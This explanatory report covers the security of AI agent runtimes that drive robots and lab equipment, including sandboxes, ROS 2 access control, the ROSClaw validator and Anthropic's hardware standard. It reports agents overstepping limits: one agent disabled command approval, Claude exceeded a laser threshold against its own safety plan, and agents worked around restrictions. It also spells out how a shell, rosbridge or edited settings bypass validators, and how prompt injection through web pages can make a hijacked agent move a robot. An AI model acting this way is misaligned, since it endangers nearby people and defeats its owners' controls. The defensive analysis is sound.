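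Most simple machines do not check who sent a command. A typical motor board executes any well-formed command it receives over USB, and has no way to distinguish the program meant to control it from another program running under the same user account. Many 3D printers accept movement commands the same way. MAVLink, a common language for controlling small drones, can carry signed messages that prove who sent them, but signing is optional. Modbus, an old and still common protocol for industrial equipment, originally had no way to verify the sender.

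ROS 2 extends this openness to the local network. By default, ROS 2 programs on the same network find each other and connect automatically if they use the same domain number, which is 0 unless somebody changes it. If the owner's laptop and the robot share a home network, a program on the laptop, such as the runtime, may be able to publish speed commands to the wheels without logging in to the robot. Giving two robots different domain numbers keeps them from interfering with each other by accident, but it doesn't keep out an intruder, who can try the other numbers.

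ROS 2 has optional security features, which developers usually set up with a set of tools called SROS2. They add three protections:

- *Authentication*: each program has a digital certificate and a secret key that prove its identity to the others.
- *Access control*: a signed file lists the topics that each program may read or publish to, so a camera program can publish images but no speeds.
- *Encryption*: other computers on the network cannot read the messages or alter them unnoticed.

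These features are off by default. The person who builds the robot has to create keys for the programs, write their permissions and update them when the software changes, which is a nuisance during development. The builder also has to choose between a strict mode, in which a program without valid keys fails to start, and a permissive one, in which it starts without protection. There are no reliable figures on how many robots use the features. A hobby robot built from the standard tutorials will normally run without them, because no step turns them on.

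With the security features on and properly configured, an intruder on the laptop who has no keys could not publish speeds to the robot. The features offer much less protection against an intruder on the robot itself. The keys are files, and if the agent and the driving program both run under the owner's account, a hijacked agent could read the keys and send speeds under the program's identity, or change the program and let it send them. It could also bypass ROS 2 and write directly to the USB port. Preventing this requires isolating the agent, so that the keys, the driving program and the port belong to an account it can't use.

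The OpenClaw advisories and tests described here all stop at the computer or an attached device, and none moved a robot. The step from there to moving a robot is inferred from how these interfaces work, though it requires no further flaw.

### What the maintainers leave to the owner

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaws in the gateway and the settings tool, most of them quickly, but they don't regard every successful attack as a flaw. They list the kinds of report they close without action, including prompt injection that doesn't get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. They also consider sending commands to an approved device to be intended behaviour. They describe command approvals as guardrails for the owner's intentions, and recommend separate computers or user accounts for people who don't trust each other.

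An attack counts as a vulnerability in OpenClaw only if it crosses a boundary that the software is supposed to enforce. A web page that persuades the robot's agent to drive at 1 metre per second does not meet this standard, because the owner gave the agent the right to drive and set no limit. An agent that turned off command approval did, and the maintainers explicitly decided against dismissing that report under the trust model. The default set-up has few such boundaries between the model and the motors, so a robot can behave very dangerously while the runtime works as designed.

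This position is reasonable for software that one person runs at their own risk, but it leaves the owner with a lot to do. The October document advises owners not to give any agent that handles untrusted content, such as web pages or signs, the tools for managing the gateway, scheduling jobs, and starting or messaging other sessions. The owner also has to decide which skills and senders to trust.

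The fixes work only if owners install them. A robot set up in mid-January 2026 and not updated since still has the ClawJacked flaw, CVE-2026-25253 and the weak protection of its settings. Updating restarts the gateway, so owners should park the robot first.

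## What does a sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox can limit the damage from a mistake or an attack because its boundary applies to every command the agent runs, whether the model misread a request or an attacker wrote the instruction. It protects what is outside the boundary, such as the owner's mailbox and the operating system. A robot's wheels are harder to protect, because an agent that drives them needs access to them through the boundary.

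### Five kinds of boundary

| Boundary | What it enforces | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The agent cannot open files and devices reserved for other accounts | A flaw that gives administrator rights, or a careless permission or sudo rule |
| Operating-system rules | A program can use only listed files and connections, even if its account has wider rights | A flaw in the kernel, or a program outside the rules that acts on the agent's behalf |
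| Container | Programs see their own set of files, processes and network connections | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or a shared folder that gives too much away |
| Virtual machine | Programs run on a simulated computer with its own kernel | A flaw in the software that simulates the hardware, or a shared folder that gives too much away |
| Dedicated computer | The agent has separate hardware without the owner's other files | An attack over the network, or a password for another computer stored on this one |

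A separate account is free and keeps the agent out of the owner's private files, but it normally still lets the agent reach the internet. Operating-system rules can restrict that access. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that in Claude Code, the owner lists the files and web domains that shell commands may access. The operating system enforces the list on each command and every program it starts, so a command cannot get round the rules by launching a script.

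All the containers on a computer share its kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can expose every container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to break out of the simulated hardware. For this reason Docker, which makes the most widely used container software, runs agents in small virtual machines. It says these would still hold an agent that escaped from its container, but this is a vendor's description of its design, not a test result. Sandboxes of deployed agents have had flaws, and OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* lists sandbox bypasses among the bugs its developers have fixed.

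The robot's on-board computer can serve as a dedicated computer if the owner keeps personal accounts off it. A hijacked agent would then find no mailbox or saved passwords there, but it would still have access to the motor board.

### OpenClaw's own sandbox

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, according to the July 2026 edition of *Sandboxing*. If the owner turns it on, shell commands and file tools run in a Docker container. The container has no network connection, cannot change its own system files, and gets an isolated workspace instead of the agent's real one. By default, OpenClaw also does not let the container share host folders that hold devices, system settings and common types of credentials. *Sandboxing* calls the result "not a perfect security boundary" but says it materially limits the damage from a foolish command.

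How much the sandbox covers depends on its mode. One mode puts every conversation in a sandbox. Another puts group chats and other channels in containers but leaves the owner's main conversation on the host. The second mode protects the host from a relative's requests in the family chat, but not from hidden instructions in a web page the agent finds when the owner asks for the motor board's manual in the main conversation. The resulting commands run with all of the owner's rights.

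The gateway always stays on the host, so the container offers no protection against someone who guesses the gateway's password. The gateway also needs permission to control Docker, which on an ordinary Linux installation is almost as powerful as administrator rights, because whoever controls Docker can start a container with access to the host's entire disk. The owner can also use OpenClaw's elevated mode to let chosen senders run shell commands outside the sandbox.

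Tools can run on another machine instead of in a local container. Running them on a spare computer keeps the agent's commands off the owner's laptop, but running them on the robot's computer puts the agent's shell on the same machine as the motor port.

### Runtimes built around isolation

NemoClaw, which Nvidia released in March 2026, puts the whole of OpenClaw inside a sandbox instead of only its tools. The platform underneath is OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, from November 2026, it combines several of the boundaries in the table:

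- *Files*: kernel rules make system folders read-only, leave the working folder writable and hide everything that the owner has not listed.
- *Processes*: the agent runs without administrator rights, and filters block the requests to the kernel that programs typically need to escape from a container or spy on other programs.
- *Network*: every outgoing connection passes through a program outside the sandbox, which refuses any destination that the owner has not listed.
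- *Credentials*: the agent gets a placeholder, and the same outside program swaps it for the real key on the way to an approved service.

The owner can change the network rules while the agent runs, but must delete and recreate the sandbox to change the file or process rules. OpenShell starts only on Linux kernel 6.2 or later, or on an older kernel with the same file protection added. Robot computers often run an older kernel from the board's manufacturer, so the owner may have to upgrade the system first.

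NanoClaw is a separate runtime designed around containers. NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed and examines what a fully hijacked agent could then do. Each active conversation has its own container, with no access to the owner's home folder or to Docker's controls. The agent can read its own configuration but cannot rewrite it. The owner can share another host folder only by adding it to an allowlist that no container can access.

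The host deletes each container when it stops, along with any program an attacker left running in it. But the agent's memory files survive, and a hijacked agent can write to them, so a false note that the hallway is closed would still be there in the next container. The document states a more general limit: "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated". For example, an agent that is allowed to drive can still drive when hijacked.

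### Sixteen attacks on four runtimes

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, NemoClaw and two other runtimes: IronClaw, a rewrite focused on security, and Nanobot, which keeps its code short. They installed each one in a virtual machine and restored a clean copy before every test. The attacks came from a malicious skill or from somebody who could message the agent. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the forbidden event occurred, so the result did not depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if any of up to three attempts worked.

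The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that made sense for each runtime.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
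| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandbox attacks tried to overwrite the agent's program code, change its settings, and obtain its standing instructions, environment variables (settings that often hold keys) and stored credentials. OpenClaw failed all five because Pirch and colleagues tested it with its default settings, which leave the sandbox off. These failures therefore don't measure how well OpenClaw's sandbox works. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers turned it on because its documentation recommends this.

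NemoClaw protected the host well but was poor at protecting people and skills from one another inside the sandbox. One person could read another's conversations with the agent, and a skill could write to the agent's memory. All four runtimes let an attacker make the agent message people it had no reason to contact. These weaknesses matter to a robot's owner because a false memory or an unauthorised message can lead the robot to move even if the attacker never reaches the host.

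Most of the tests used one open model, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters. Pirch and colleagues repeated them on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, and most of the attacks still worked, some after they were reworded. The results are from spring 2026, and all four projects have changed their code since then.

### The limits of OpenClaw 2.0

Version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions, which let several people work with one agent. The owner decides whether each guest may read, suggest changes, work on a draft or take part directly. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) notes that, according to OpenClaw's developers, these settings are not a security boundary. The robot's owner should therefore not rely on the read-only setting to stop an untrustworthy guest from driving it. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's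 Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reports that the project considers the release ready for one operator or one team, but not for services with separate customers.

Help Net Security also found that the new incognito mode keeps the conversation out of the normal transcript and memory files, but the model's provider still receives every message. Tools can still change files and contact other services, so an incognito conversation can still move the robot. The browser app also stores part of a transcript unencrypted in the browser's profile to start faster, and other programs in the owner's account could read it there.

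The release improved some things too. The set-up program now stops a network installation that would leave OpenClaw open to anyone without a login.

OpenClaw's developers had answered more general criticism months earlier. In their post on getting safer in public, with figures up to April 30, they say that 746 of 1,309 security reports were invalid, and that many of them described the agent doing what it was built to do. They also object to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The developers say the researchers ran OpenClaw with administrator commands, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get.

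This objection is only partly convincing. Administrator commands and disabled guardrails make an installation less secure than usual, but OpenClaw allows broad shell access and runs without a sandbox by default. Pirch and colleagues used the recommended settings, and all sixteen of their attacks still succeeded. The post itself advises groups to turn on sandboxing.

### Giving the sandbox the motor port

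Suppose the wheeled robot's owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox and changes nothing else. The container has no access to the device file that Linux uses to represent the motor board, and no network through which to reach ROS 2. The sandbox protects the owner's files and prevents the agent from misusing the wheels, but it also prevents the agent from moving the robot when the owner asks.

The obvious remedy is to pass the USB port into the container. The crude way is to run a privileged container, which gets access to the host's devices and much of the administrator's power. Baeldung's tutorial shows how to expose a device without those extra privileges, which is much safer for the host. Even if a board is visible inside the container, the program can't use it unless its account has permission to open the port. OpenShell adds its own file rules, so the owner would also have to list the port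 in them.

Owners have a practical reason to open more than one port. Linux may give a USB device a new name when someone unplugs it and plugs it in again, so a rule that allows only the old name stops working. Kumaran's *feat(orchestration): add usb_passthrough option for service containers* describes an option that avoids this by sharing the whole devices folder and allowing access to two common families of USB serial devices. The option is on by default for one shared service. On a workbench with a robot, a 3D printer and a laboratory pump, an option like this could give an agent that needs one of the machines access to all three.

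Once the port is available inside the sandbox, the agent can bypass ROS 2 and send the motor board anything the board accepts, including new firmware on some boards. It can drive the robot at its full speed of 1 metre per second instead of the usual 0.2, which gives the robot 25 times the energy in a collision. The sandbox still protects the mailbox on the host.

A stronger sandbox would not help here. If the owner passes the port to a virtual machine, programs inside that machine can control the board just as completely. The isolation protects the host's kernel from the agent, but not the motor board.

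Connecting the sandbox to the robot's network has a similar effect, because ROS 2 is open by default to other programs on that network. ROS 2 users often give a container the host's network connection so that programs find each other automatically, but OpenClaw blocks that setting, so the owner would have to build a separate network for the container and the robot. On the home network, the agent could also try to reach the printer, the router and every other device.

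Some machines use a CAN bus, a shared cable common in cars and larger robots, instead of a serial port. Linux programs reach it through a special type of network connection, and OpenShell's filters block all but a few ordinary types. An agent inside OpenShell therefore can't command motors on a CAN bus directly, whatever the owner lists in the file rules, and needs another program to do it.

### A separate program that holds the port

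The alternative is to leave the port outside the sandbox and give it to a driving program with its own user account. The agent can then only send requests, such as "drive one metre at 0.2 metres per second", to that program through a local connection the owner opens for this purpose. The driving program accepts or rejects each request and sends the speeds for accepted requests to the board.

Docker's guide to running OpenClaw in a sandbox uses this arrangement for the language model. The model runs outside the sandbox, and the agent sends requests to it through a local address but has no control over the hardware that runs the model.

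Operating systems protect disks in a similar way. To write to a disk, an ordinary program must send the kernel a system call, a request in a fixed form, and the kernel checks the program's rights before doing anything. Pirch and colleagues propose applying this design to the whole agent, treating the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel. File changes, network access, shell commands and credential use would go through narrow interfaces that check each request. Skills could not replace a trusted tool with their own version, and the agent could add to its logs but not rewrite them.

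This limits what a hijacked agent can do on the robot. If the driving program accepts at most 0.2 metres per second, the agent cannot order a speed of 1 metre per second. It cannot replace the firmware, because it cannot send raw bytes to the board. It also cannot read the ROS 2 security keys if the driving program's account owns them.

Running the driving program outside the container is also safer when the container stops. NanoClaw kills a container after 30 minutes without activity, or sooner if it goes silent after taking a message. This is sensible for a chat assistant, but if the container had the motor port open, stopping it during a movement could leave the wheels turning. A separate driving program keeps running, finishes the metre it was told to drive, and stops the wheels.

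Several conditions have to hold for the separation to work:

- The agent's account must have no permission to open the port and no route to administrator rights, including through Docker.
- The agent must not be able to change the driving program, its settings or the file that starts it.
- The ROS 2 topic for speeds must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent can publish speeds there and skip the driving program.
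- The driving program must treat every request as data and never copy any of it into a shell command.

Pirch and colleagues argue that moving a function into a separate component only helps if the component has fewer rights and something controls access to it. A driving program that runs under the agent's account is a separate process, but the agent can stop it and open the port itself.

On a robot, the agent's container also needs limits on processor and memory use. NanoClaw lets the owner set these limits but has none by default. On a small on-board computer, a busy agent could then slow down the driving program without accessing it. If the stop command came half a second late, the robot would roll another 10 centimetres at its indoor speed.

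Even with these safeguards, the agent can make permitted movements at the wrong time. If the stairs are five metres away and each request may cover one metre, five valid requests take the robot to the edge in 25 seconds. The separation prevents the agent from bypassing the driving program's rules, but someone still has to choose rules that keep the robot away from the stairs.

### Credentials and outgoing connections

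A sandbox can hide the owner's files, but the agent still needs credentials for its work, such as the key to a paid language model or the login for a chat account. If these are inside the sandbox, a hijacked agent can copy them without escaping. The attacker could then use them from another computer, even after the owner has deleted the sandbox.

Without a sandbox, finding credentials takes no special skill. OpenClaw 2.0's set-up program searches the computer for existing ChatGPT and Claude logins and offers to use them. Malware running under the same account could search the same places. OpenClaw's sandbox does not pass the host's environment variables to the container, so an owner has to supply a key deliberately. But anyone who controls Docker can read a key supplied through the container's settings.

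NanoClaw and OpenShell keep the real keys outside the sandbox and insert them into requests as they leave. A hijacked agent therefore cannot steal a key, but it can still use one to spend the owner's money on a paid service or to send commands to a robot through the maker's cloud service. The owner also needs to restrict what each key allows, for example by giving the agent a key that lets it read the robot's battery level but not start a drive.

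Outgoing connections need their own limit because an attacker can use them to steal data or download new malware. OpenClaw's sandbox has no network access by default, and the agent still works because the gateway, which runs outside the sandbox, contacts the model. Data can still leave through chat, since the agent can read a file in the sandbox and put its contents into a message that the gateway sends.

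NanoClaw makes the opposite choice and gives its containers normal internet access by default, according to its hardening guide. It configures programs to send their traffic through the service that inserts the keys, but a hijacked agent can use a program that ignores this setting. The optional lockdown blocks every other route, but it also breaks tools that need a direct connection. Most robot owners could accept that once setup is finished and the agent has stopped downloading drivers.

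OpenShell's rules can be more specific. They can name the program as well as the destination, so that only the version-control tool Git may contact GitHub. For web services, they can also limit the type of request and the address within the site. But by default, OpenShell logs requests that break these finer rules and doesn't block them. If an owner allows the agent to request the robot's status page but forbids its driving page, the agent can still drive the robot until the owner switches the rule from "audit" to "enforce".

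The owner can also approve new destinations while the agent works. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, from October 2026, warns that an approval lasts until the owner deletes and recreates the sandbox. A permission given for one driver download would still apply months later in the same sandbox.

NemoClaw's Personal setting is the riskiest choice for someone with machines at home. It lets every program in the sandbox connect to public and private addresses on ports 80 and 443, the standard ports for web traffic, without asking again. Private addresses include those of devices on the home network, and many 3D printers and some robots have a control page on port 80. An owner who picks this setting so the agent can browse the web may also let it operate any of these machines that doesn't require a login.

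## Can limited commands replace full access?

A driving program outside the sandbox can refuse only what its rules cover, so somebody has to decide which commands a robot's agent may send and within what limits. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines these commands and limits for OpenClaw. It describes a plugin that runs inside the gateway and connects OpenClaw to robots that run ROS 2. The plugin gives the model eight tools and checks each call before the robot receives anything.

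### Eight tools and a validator

The table lists the tools and the rules that Cardenas and colleagues set for a TurtleBot3, the small wheeled research robot.

| Tool | What it does | Rule on the TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|
| ros2_publish | Sends a message to a topic, such as a speed | Speed topic only |
| ros2_subscribe | Reads a topic, such as distance readings | Listed sensors only |
| ros2_service | Asks another program for one quick job | Disabled |
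| ros2_action | Starts a longer job | Driving to a position only |
| ros2_param_get | Reads a program's setting | Not specified |
| ros2_param_set | Changes a program's setting | Disabled |
| ros2_list_topics | Lists the topics on the robot | Not specified |
| ros2_camera | Takes a camera picture | Listed cameras only |

The access is narrow because of the allowlist in the right-hand column, not because there are only eight tools. Without the allowlist, the publishing tool could in principle address any topic on the robot.

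Cardenas and colleagues describe the boundary between model and robot as a contract with four parts, ⟨*A*, *O*, *V*, *L*⟩:

- *A* is the list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. A helper program finds the robot's topics, services and actions, and ROSClaw adds them to the model's instructions along with the speed limits. An interface on this list still needs the allowlist's permission.
- *O* converts the robot's sensor data into one common format. If a model can't read pictures, a second model turns each camera frame into a written description.
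- *V* is the validator. It takes a proposed call *u*, the safety policy *P* and the robot's capabilities *M*, and returns a decision and a reason: (*d*, *r*) = *V*(*u*; *P*, *M*), where *d* is either ALLOW or BLOCK.
- *L* is a log to which ROSClaw can only add. Each entry holds the time, the observation, the proposed call, the decision, the reason and the outcome.

For speeds, the TurtleBot3's policy requires a forward speed of at most 1.0 metre per second and a turning rate of at most 1.5 radians per second, or about 86 degrees. Suppose a user asks the robot to spin on the spot as fast as it can, and the model proposes a forward speed of 0 and a turning rate of 1.8:

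1. OpenClaw pauses the call before running it, and ROSClaw's validator receives it.
2. The validator finds the publishing tool and the speed topic on the allowlist, so it goes on to the numbers.
3. The forward speed passes, because 0 is below 1.0. The turning rate fails, because 1.8 is above 1.5. A command has to pass both tests, so the decision is BLOCK.
4. ROSClaw publishes nothing, logs the attempt and returns the reason to the model.
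5. The model tries again with 0 and 1.5. The validator allows this, and the robot makes a full turn in about 4.2 seconds.

An ordinary speed cap would have lowered the turning rate to 1.5 and let the command through. ROSClaw instead rejects the whole command, so the model gets feedback that the turning rate was too high, but the robot has to wait for the model's next answer. In the experiments, each model turn took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average.

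A command within the limits may still drive the robot into a table leg, because the standard validator checks speeds and interfaces but not the robot's surroundings. ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward movement when the lidar detects something within 35 centimetres. If this guard, like the validator, acts only before a command runs, it can't stop a robot that is already moving when a child steps in front of it. Cardenas and colleagues leave collision avoidance to other layers and say their rules are not formal safety certificates.

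For navigation goals, the validator instead confirms that the goal goes to the permitted navigation action, and the robot's navigation software then chooses the speeds. Blocking changes to settings is therefore important, because an agent could otherwise make the robot move fast by raising the navigation software's top speed, without publishing a fast speed itself.

### Results on three robots

Cardenas and colleagues used a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick controlled the robots. These models date from early 2026 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the results don't show which model is safest now.

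Of the 40 tasks, 20 had a clear goal, such as moving one metre or patrolling between three points. Ten were open to interpretation, such as "Do a little dance", and ten were adversarial requests to break the limits, for example by moving at maximum speed. On the TurtleBot3, each model tried each task ten times. The other two robots had fewer structured tasks and only five trials of each adversarial task. The ranges in the table run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

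| Robot | Structured tasks completed | Adversarial prompts with a blocked proposal |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot3 | 66.8% to 86.5% | 9% to 43% |
| Go2 | 61.5% to 83.0% | 12% to 48% |
| G1 | 54.0% to 76.5% | 14% to 54% |

The validator blocked every proposal that broke the policy. On the TurtleBot3, it blocked about 250 calls over 400 adversarial prompts. When a model's proposed speed was too high, it was typically 1.2 to 1.6 times the limit.

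The interception rate of 100% shows that the code applied its own rules reliably, but not that the robot was safe. Cardenas and colleagues counted an attempt to break the policy only when the validator blocked something, so a dangerous command that the policy didn't cover would not have counted. The manufacturer rates the Waffle Pi's top speed at 0.26 metres per second, so a forward limit of 1.0 metres per second could only reject speeds the robot couldn't reach. The turning limit was within the robot's range. The owner of the small wheeled robot would have to lower the forward limit to 0.2, because at 1.0 the validator would allow the motors' full speed.

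The open-ended tasks also show that a speed limit leaves many choices about movement to the model. When told to "Shake and bake", an American expression for hurrying up, Claude swung the TurtleBot3 from side to side and then drove it forward. GPT-5.2 moved it back and forth, Gemini drove it in a spiral, and Llama sent one short forward command. All four models had the same limits, so an owner who switches models can get quite different movements without changing any safety setting.

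### Telling the model its limits

Cardenas and colleagues also compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that lets a language model operate ROS robots. They tested both with GPT-5.2, the TurtleBot3 and the same enforced limits, with and without including the limits in the model's instructions. When the model could read the limits, the share of adversarial prompts that led to a blocked proposal fell from 22% to 14% with ROSA and from 12% to 9% with ROSClaw.

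Each condition had 100 adversarial prompts, so the drops amount to eight and three prompts, and either could be due to chance. But both frameworks showed a drop, and the number of blocked calls per prompt also fell in both. Showing the limits has no downside and probably prevents some failed attempts.

A small test with real equipment suggests that an agent may not obey numerical limits in a prompt. In *I Gave Claude a Laser*, a physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5 to the power supply of a cheap laser diode. Claude had to estimate the current at which the diode starts to emit laser light, without reaching that current. Warnings that the laser could injure the eyes of people in the room made no difference. When asked for a safety plan first, Claude wrote sensible plans but then broke them, often in its first step.

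A prompt that gave 0.5 milliwatts as the sign of laser light helped Claude notice its error, but Claude still crossed the threshold three times in that run. Claude deliberately stayed below the threshold in only one run. The prompt for that run also gave the usual range for such diodes and asked only for a safe lower bound, and Claude raised the current in small steps and stopped in time. One success is very little evidence, and the physicist recommends hardware interlocks, which cut the power when a reading passes a set value.

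Blocking a command doesn't always change the model's behaviour either. In 19% of the failures in ROSClaw's tests, the model kept resending the blocked command unchanged. The share ranged from 4% to 31% depending on the model. ROSClaw had no automatic way to break such a loop, though Cardenas and colleagues plan a limit on retries that would trigger a fallback or an emergency stop. On a wheeled robot the loop mostly wastes time, but a drone also uses up its battery while it waits for a valid command.

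### The same agent with a shell

Cardenas and colleagues restrict their guarantee to commands that ROSClaw mediates. They name some ways round a plain speed check, such as other command topics, unvetted services and changes to settings, and the allowlist closes these. The shell is not among them. If the same OpenClaw agent keeps its shell tool on the robot's computer, the guarantee fails as follows:

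1. By default, the wheels' driver doesn't check which program sent a speed.
2. A shell can start programs other than ROSClaw. ROS 2 even comes with general-purpose command-line tools for sending messages, so the agent doesn't have to write anything.
3. OpenClaw can pass a shell call to the validator before running it, but the validator then receives a line of text instead of a topic and two speeds. The line may do no more than start a script that the agent wrote an hour earlier. No inspection of that line can reliably tell how fast the wheels will turn.
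4. The speed reaches the driver without a comparison to the limit, and ROSClaw's log has no record of it as a movement. The interception rate would still be 100%, because the validator never handled the command as a movement.
5. The shell may also be able to change ROSClaw's settings or code, which are files on the same computer. After that, even calls through the eight tools would face the wrong limit.

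A model with a shell could bypass the validator even without an attacker. When the validator blocks a command, it returns a reason so that the model will make a new plan. The model can then choose a lower speed, take another route or give up, but if it has a shell, it can also send the same speed without going through the validator. Agents have already worked around restrictions on websites and servers. ROSClaw's experiments did not measure how often a model would do this with a robot, so the risk is an inference from those cases and from how ROS 2 works.

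An owner may also install a way around ROSClaw's validator by accident. ClawHub's *ROS 2 Skill* gives an OpenClaw agent instructions for driving robots through a command-line script. Its safety rules are called "hard constraints", but they are instructions for the model to follow. If the owner installs this skill alongside ROSClaw, the agent has two ways to drive the robot, and the validator's speed limits apply only to commands sent through ROSClaw.

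ROSClaw can also run on a laptop and reach the robot through rosbridge, a program that relays ROS 2 messages over a network connection. A shell on the laptop can normally open the same connection.

One remedy is to remove the shell from the agent that drives the robot, along with the tools for editing files, installing skills and controlling other sessions. The agent then has no general tool for bypassing the eight limited commands. The alternative is to keep the shell and move the check somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a driving program that runs under another account. This takes more work, but the check still works if the owner later turns on a tool by mistake.

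### AgenticROS

AgenticROS is a similar open-source project, and its installation instructions point to the account of PlaiPin, which also publishes ROSClaw's code. *AgenticROS* (Matthieu, 2026) lists versions for OpenClaw, NemoClaw, Claude and Gemini. The agent can run on the robot's own computer, on another machine in the same network or in the cloud. Matthieu recommends the robot's own computer for single robots, but any shell the agent can still use is then also closest to the motors.

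AgenticROS (2026) goes beyond ROSClaw by offering named capabilities such as "take_snapshot", "find_object" and "follow_person". The agent can chain these into a mission, in which one step uses the result of another. For simple requests, pattern-matching code can turn a sentence into a mission without a language model, using only capabilities that the robot has registered. If someone cancels a mission, however, it stops only after the current step finishes, so a long drive could continue for a while.

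Named capabilities are easier to limit than topics, because an owner can permit "take_snapshot" without knowing which topic the camera uses. But they don't replace the general tools. Context7's *AgenticROS*, an automatically generated summary of the documentation, still lists tools for publishing to any topic and for changing settings. Skills can add more tools, so the list can grow after the owner has reviewed it.

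Context7's summary also describes limits on the robot's speed and the area where it may drive, but is inconsistent about where the software enforces them. It mentions a safety check in the OpenClaw plugin, but elsewhere says the limits apply in the shared layer that connects every agent to the robot. A check in the plugin might not cover Claude and Gemini, so an owner who uses several agents should test the limits with each of them.

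AgenticROS can run inside NemoClaw while ROS 2 and rosbridge stay on the host. The owner then has to open rosbridge's network port to the sandbox. The sandbox protects the host's files, but unless rosbridge has its own restrictions, a shell inside the sandbox can also send speed commands through that port.

A speed limit must also suit the robot's shape. A tall robot could tip over during a sharp turn that would be safe for a low one, even if its forward speed and turning rate are within their limits. In *Working on a New AgenticROS Physical AI ROS Robot*, Matthieu presented a tall robot on a small wheeled base. A fellow developer asked whether anything independent of the agent could refuse a movement because of the robot's tilt, its speed or an obstacle.

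### Read and write

On August 27, 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which applies limited commands to laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and it works with other companies' models as well as Claude. Each device gets a driver with a few basic commands, mainly "read" and "write", which an agent might use, for example, to read a temperature or set a new one.

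The driver also includes information that people usually keep in a paper manual or in their heads, such as the weight of a robot arm. A user enters this information in plain language or by answering an agent's questions about the equipment. The driver then produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits "will be enforced". The agent can control devices through the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting AI programs to tools), a command line or code files.

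A limit in a file may only inform the model, or code may check it before the device acts. The laser test showed how weak the first kind can be. Anthropic promises the second kind, and its partners describe the limits the same way. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) states that MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. A microscopist at Janelia, cited in the blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, says that an agent can't accidentally raise the laser power high enough to bleach a sample.

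MBF Bioscience, which makes software for laser-scanning microscopes, describes more concretely what enforcement involves. Its driver checks a complete configuration before the microscope can start and allows only a few settings to change during a run. An emergency stop goes straight to the hardware instead of waiting behind other commands. The company was still testing this driver and had not released it.

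Public evidence does not establish how hard these limits are to bypass. At the end of August, noze's *Model Hardware Standard* found that neither the specification nor a written security model was public. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026), the announcement gave no details of how devices would verify an agent's identity, restrict its role or log its commands. A separate QuEra statement (2026) says agents inherit the limits "by default", which leaves open who can change them.

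These details matter because MHS offers the command line and code files as normal ways to operate a device. An agent that uses them may have about as much freedom as one with a shell. If the driver runs under the agent's account, the agent may be able to bypass it and use the manufacturer's original interface. The agent can't avoid the check that way if it runs inside the instrument or on a separate computer.

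Such a file may also become subject to regulation. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and covers safety functions that use AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may be producing a regulated component.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the safeguards by creating six faults, noze reports: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is encouraging, but a system that missed a third of such faults would still block all six about 9% of the time. The tests also covered only ordinary laboratory problems, not attempts by an agent to get round a limit.

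### Scripts that run without the agent

The MHS pilots also show an agent using limited commands to develop a script that can take over its task. Anthropic describes Claude repeatedly adjusting a laser and checking with a camera how the beam had moved, until it understood the effect. It then wrote a fixed script that aligns the laser with one command.

QuEra, which builds quantum computers, applied the idea to a harder problem. Its lasers must hold a precise frequency, and when a strong disturbance knocks one off that frequency, an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night. Engineers had written a recovery script by hand, which according to noze worked 58% of the time. Claude then ran its own experiments through MHS on a separate test system, while people set the scope and reviewed the work.

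The resulting program restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%) across seven types of disturbance, taking between 0.9 and about 14 seconds. It correctly reported the other five as failures. The laser also lost its setting by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered it each time. QuEra's engineers can read the whole program, and no model makes decisions while it runs. A hidden instruction in a web page can't change the program's behaviour, because it doesn't read web pages or interpret text. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) adds that such scripts cost less to run than a model that decides each step.

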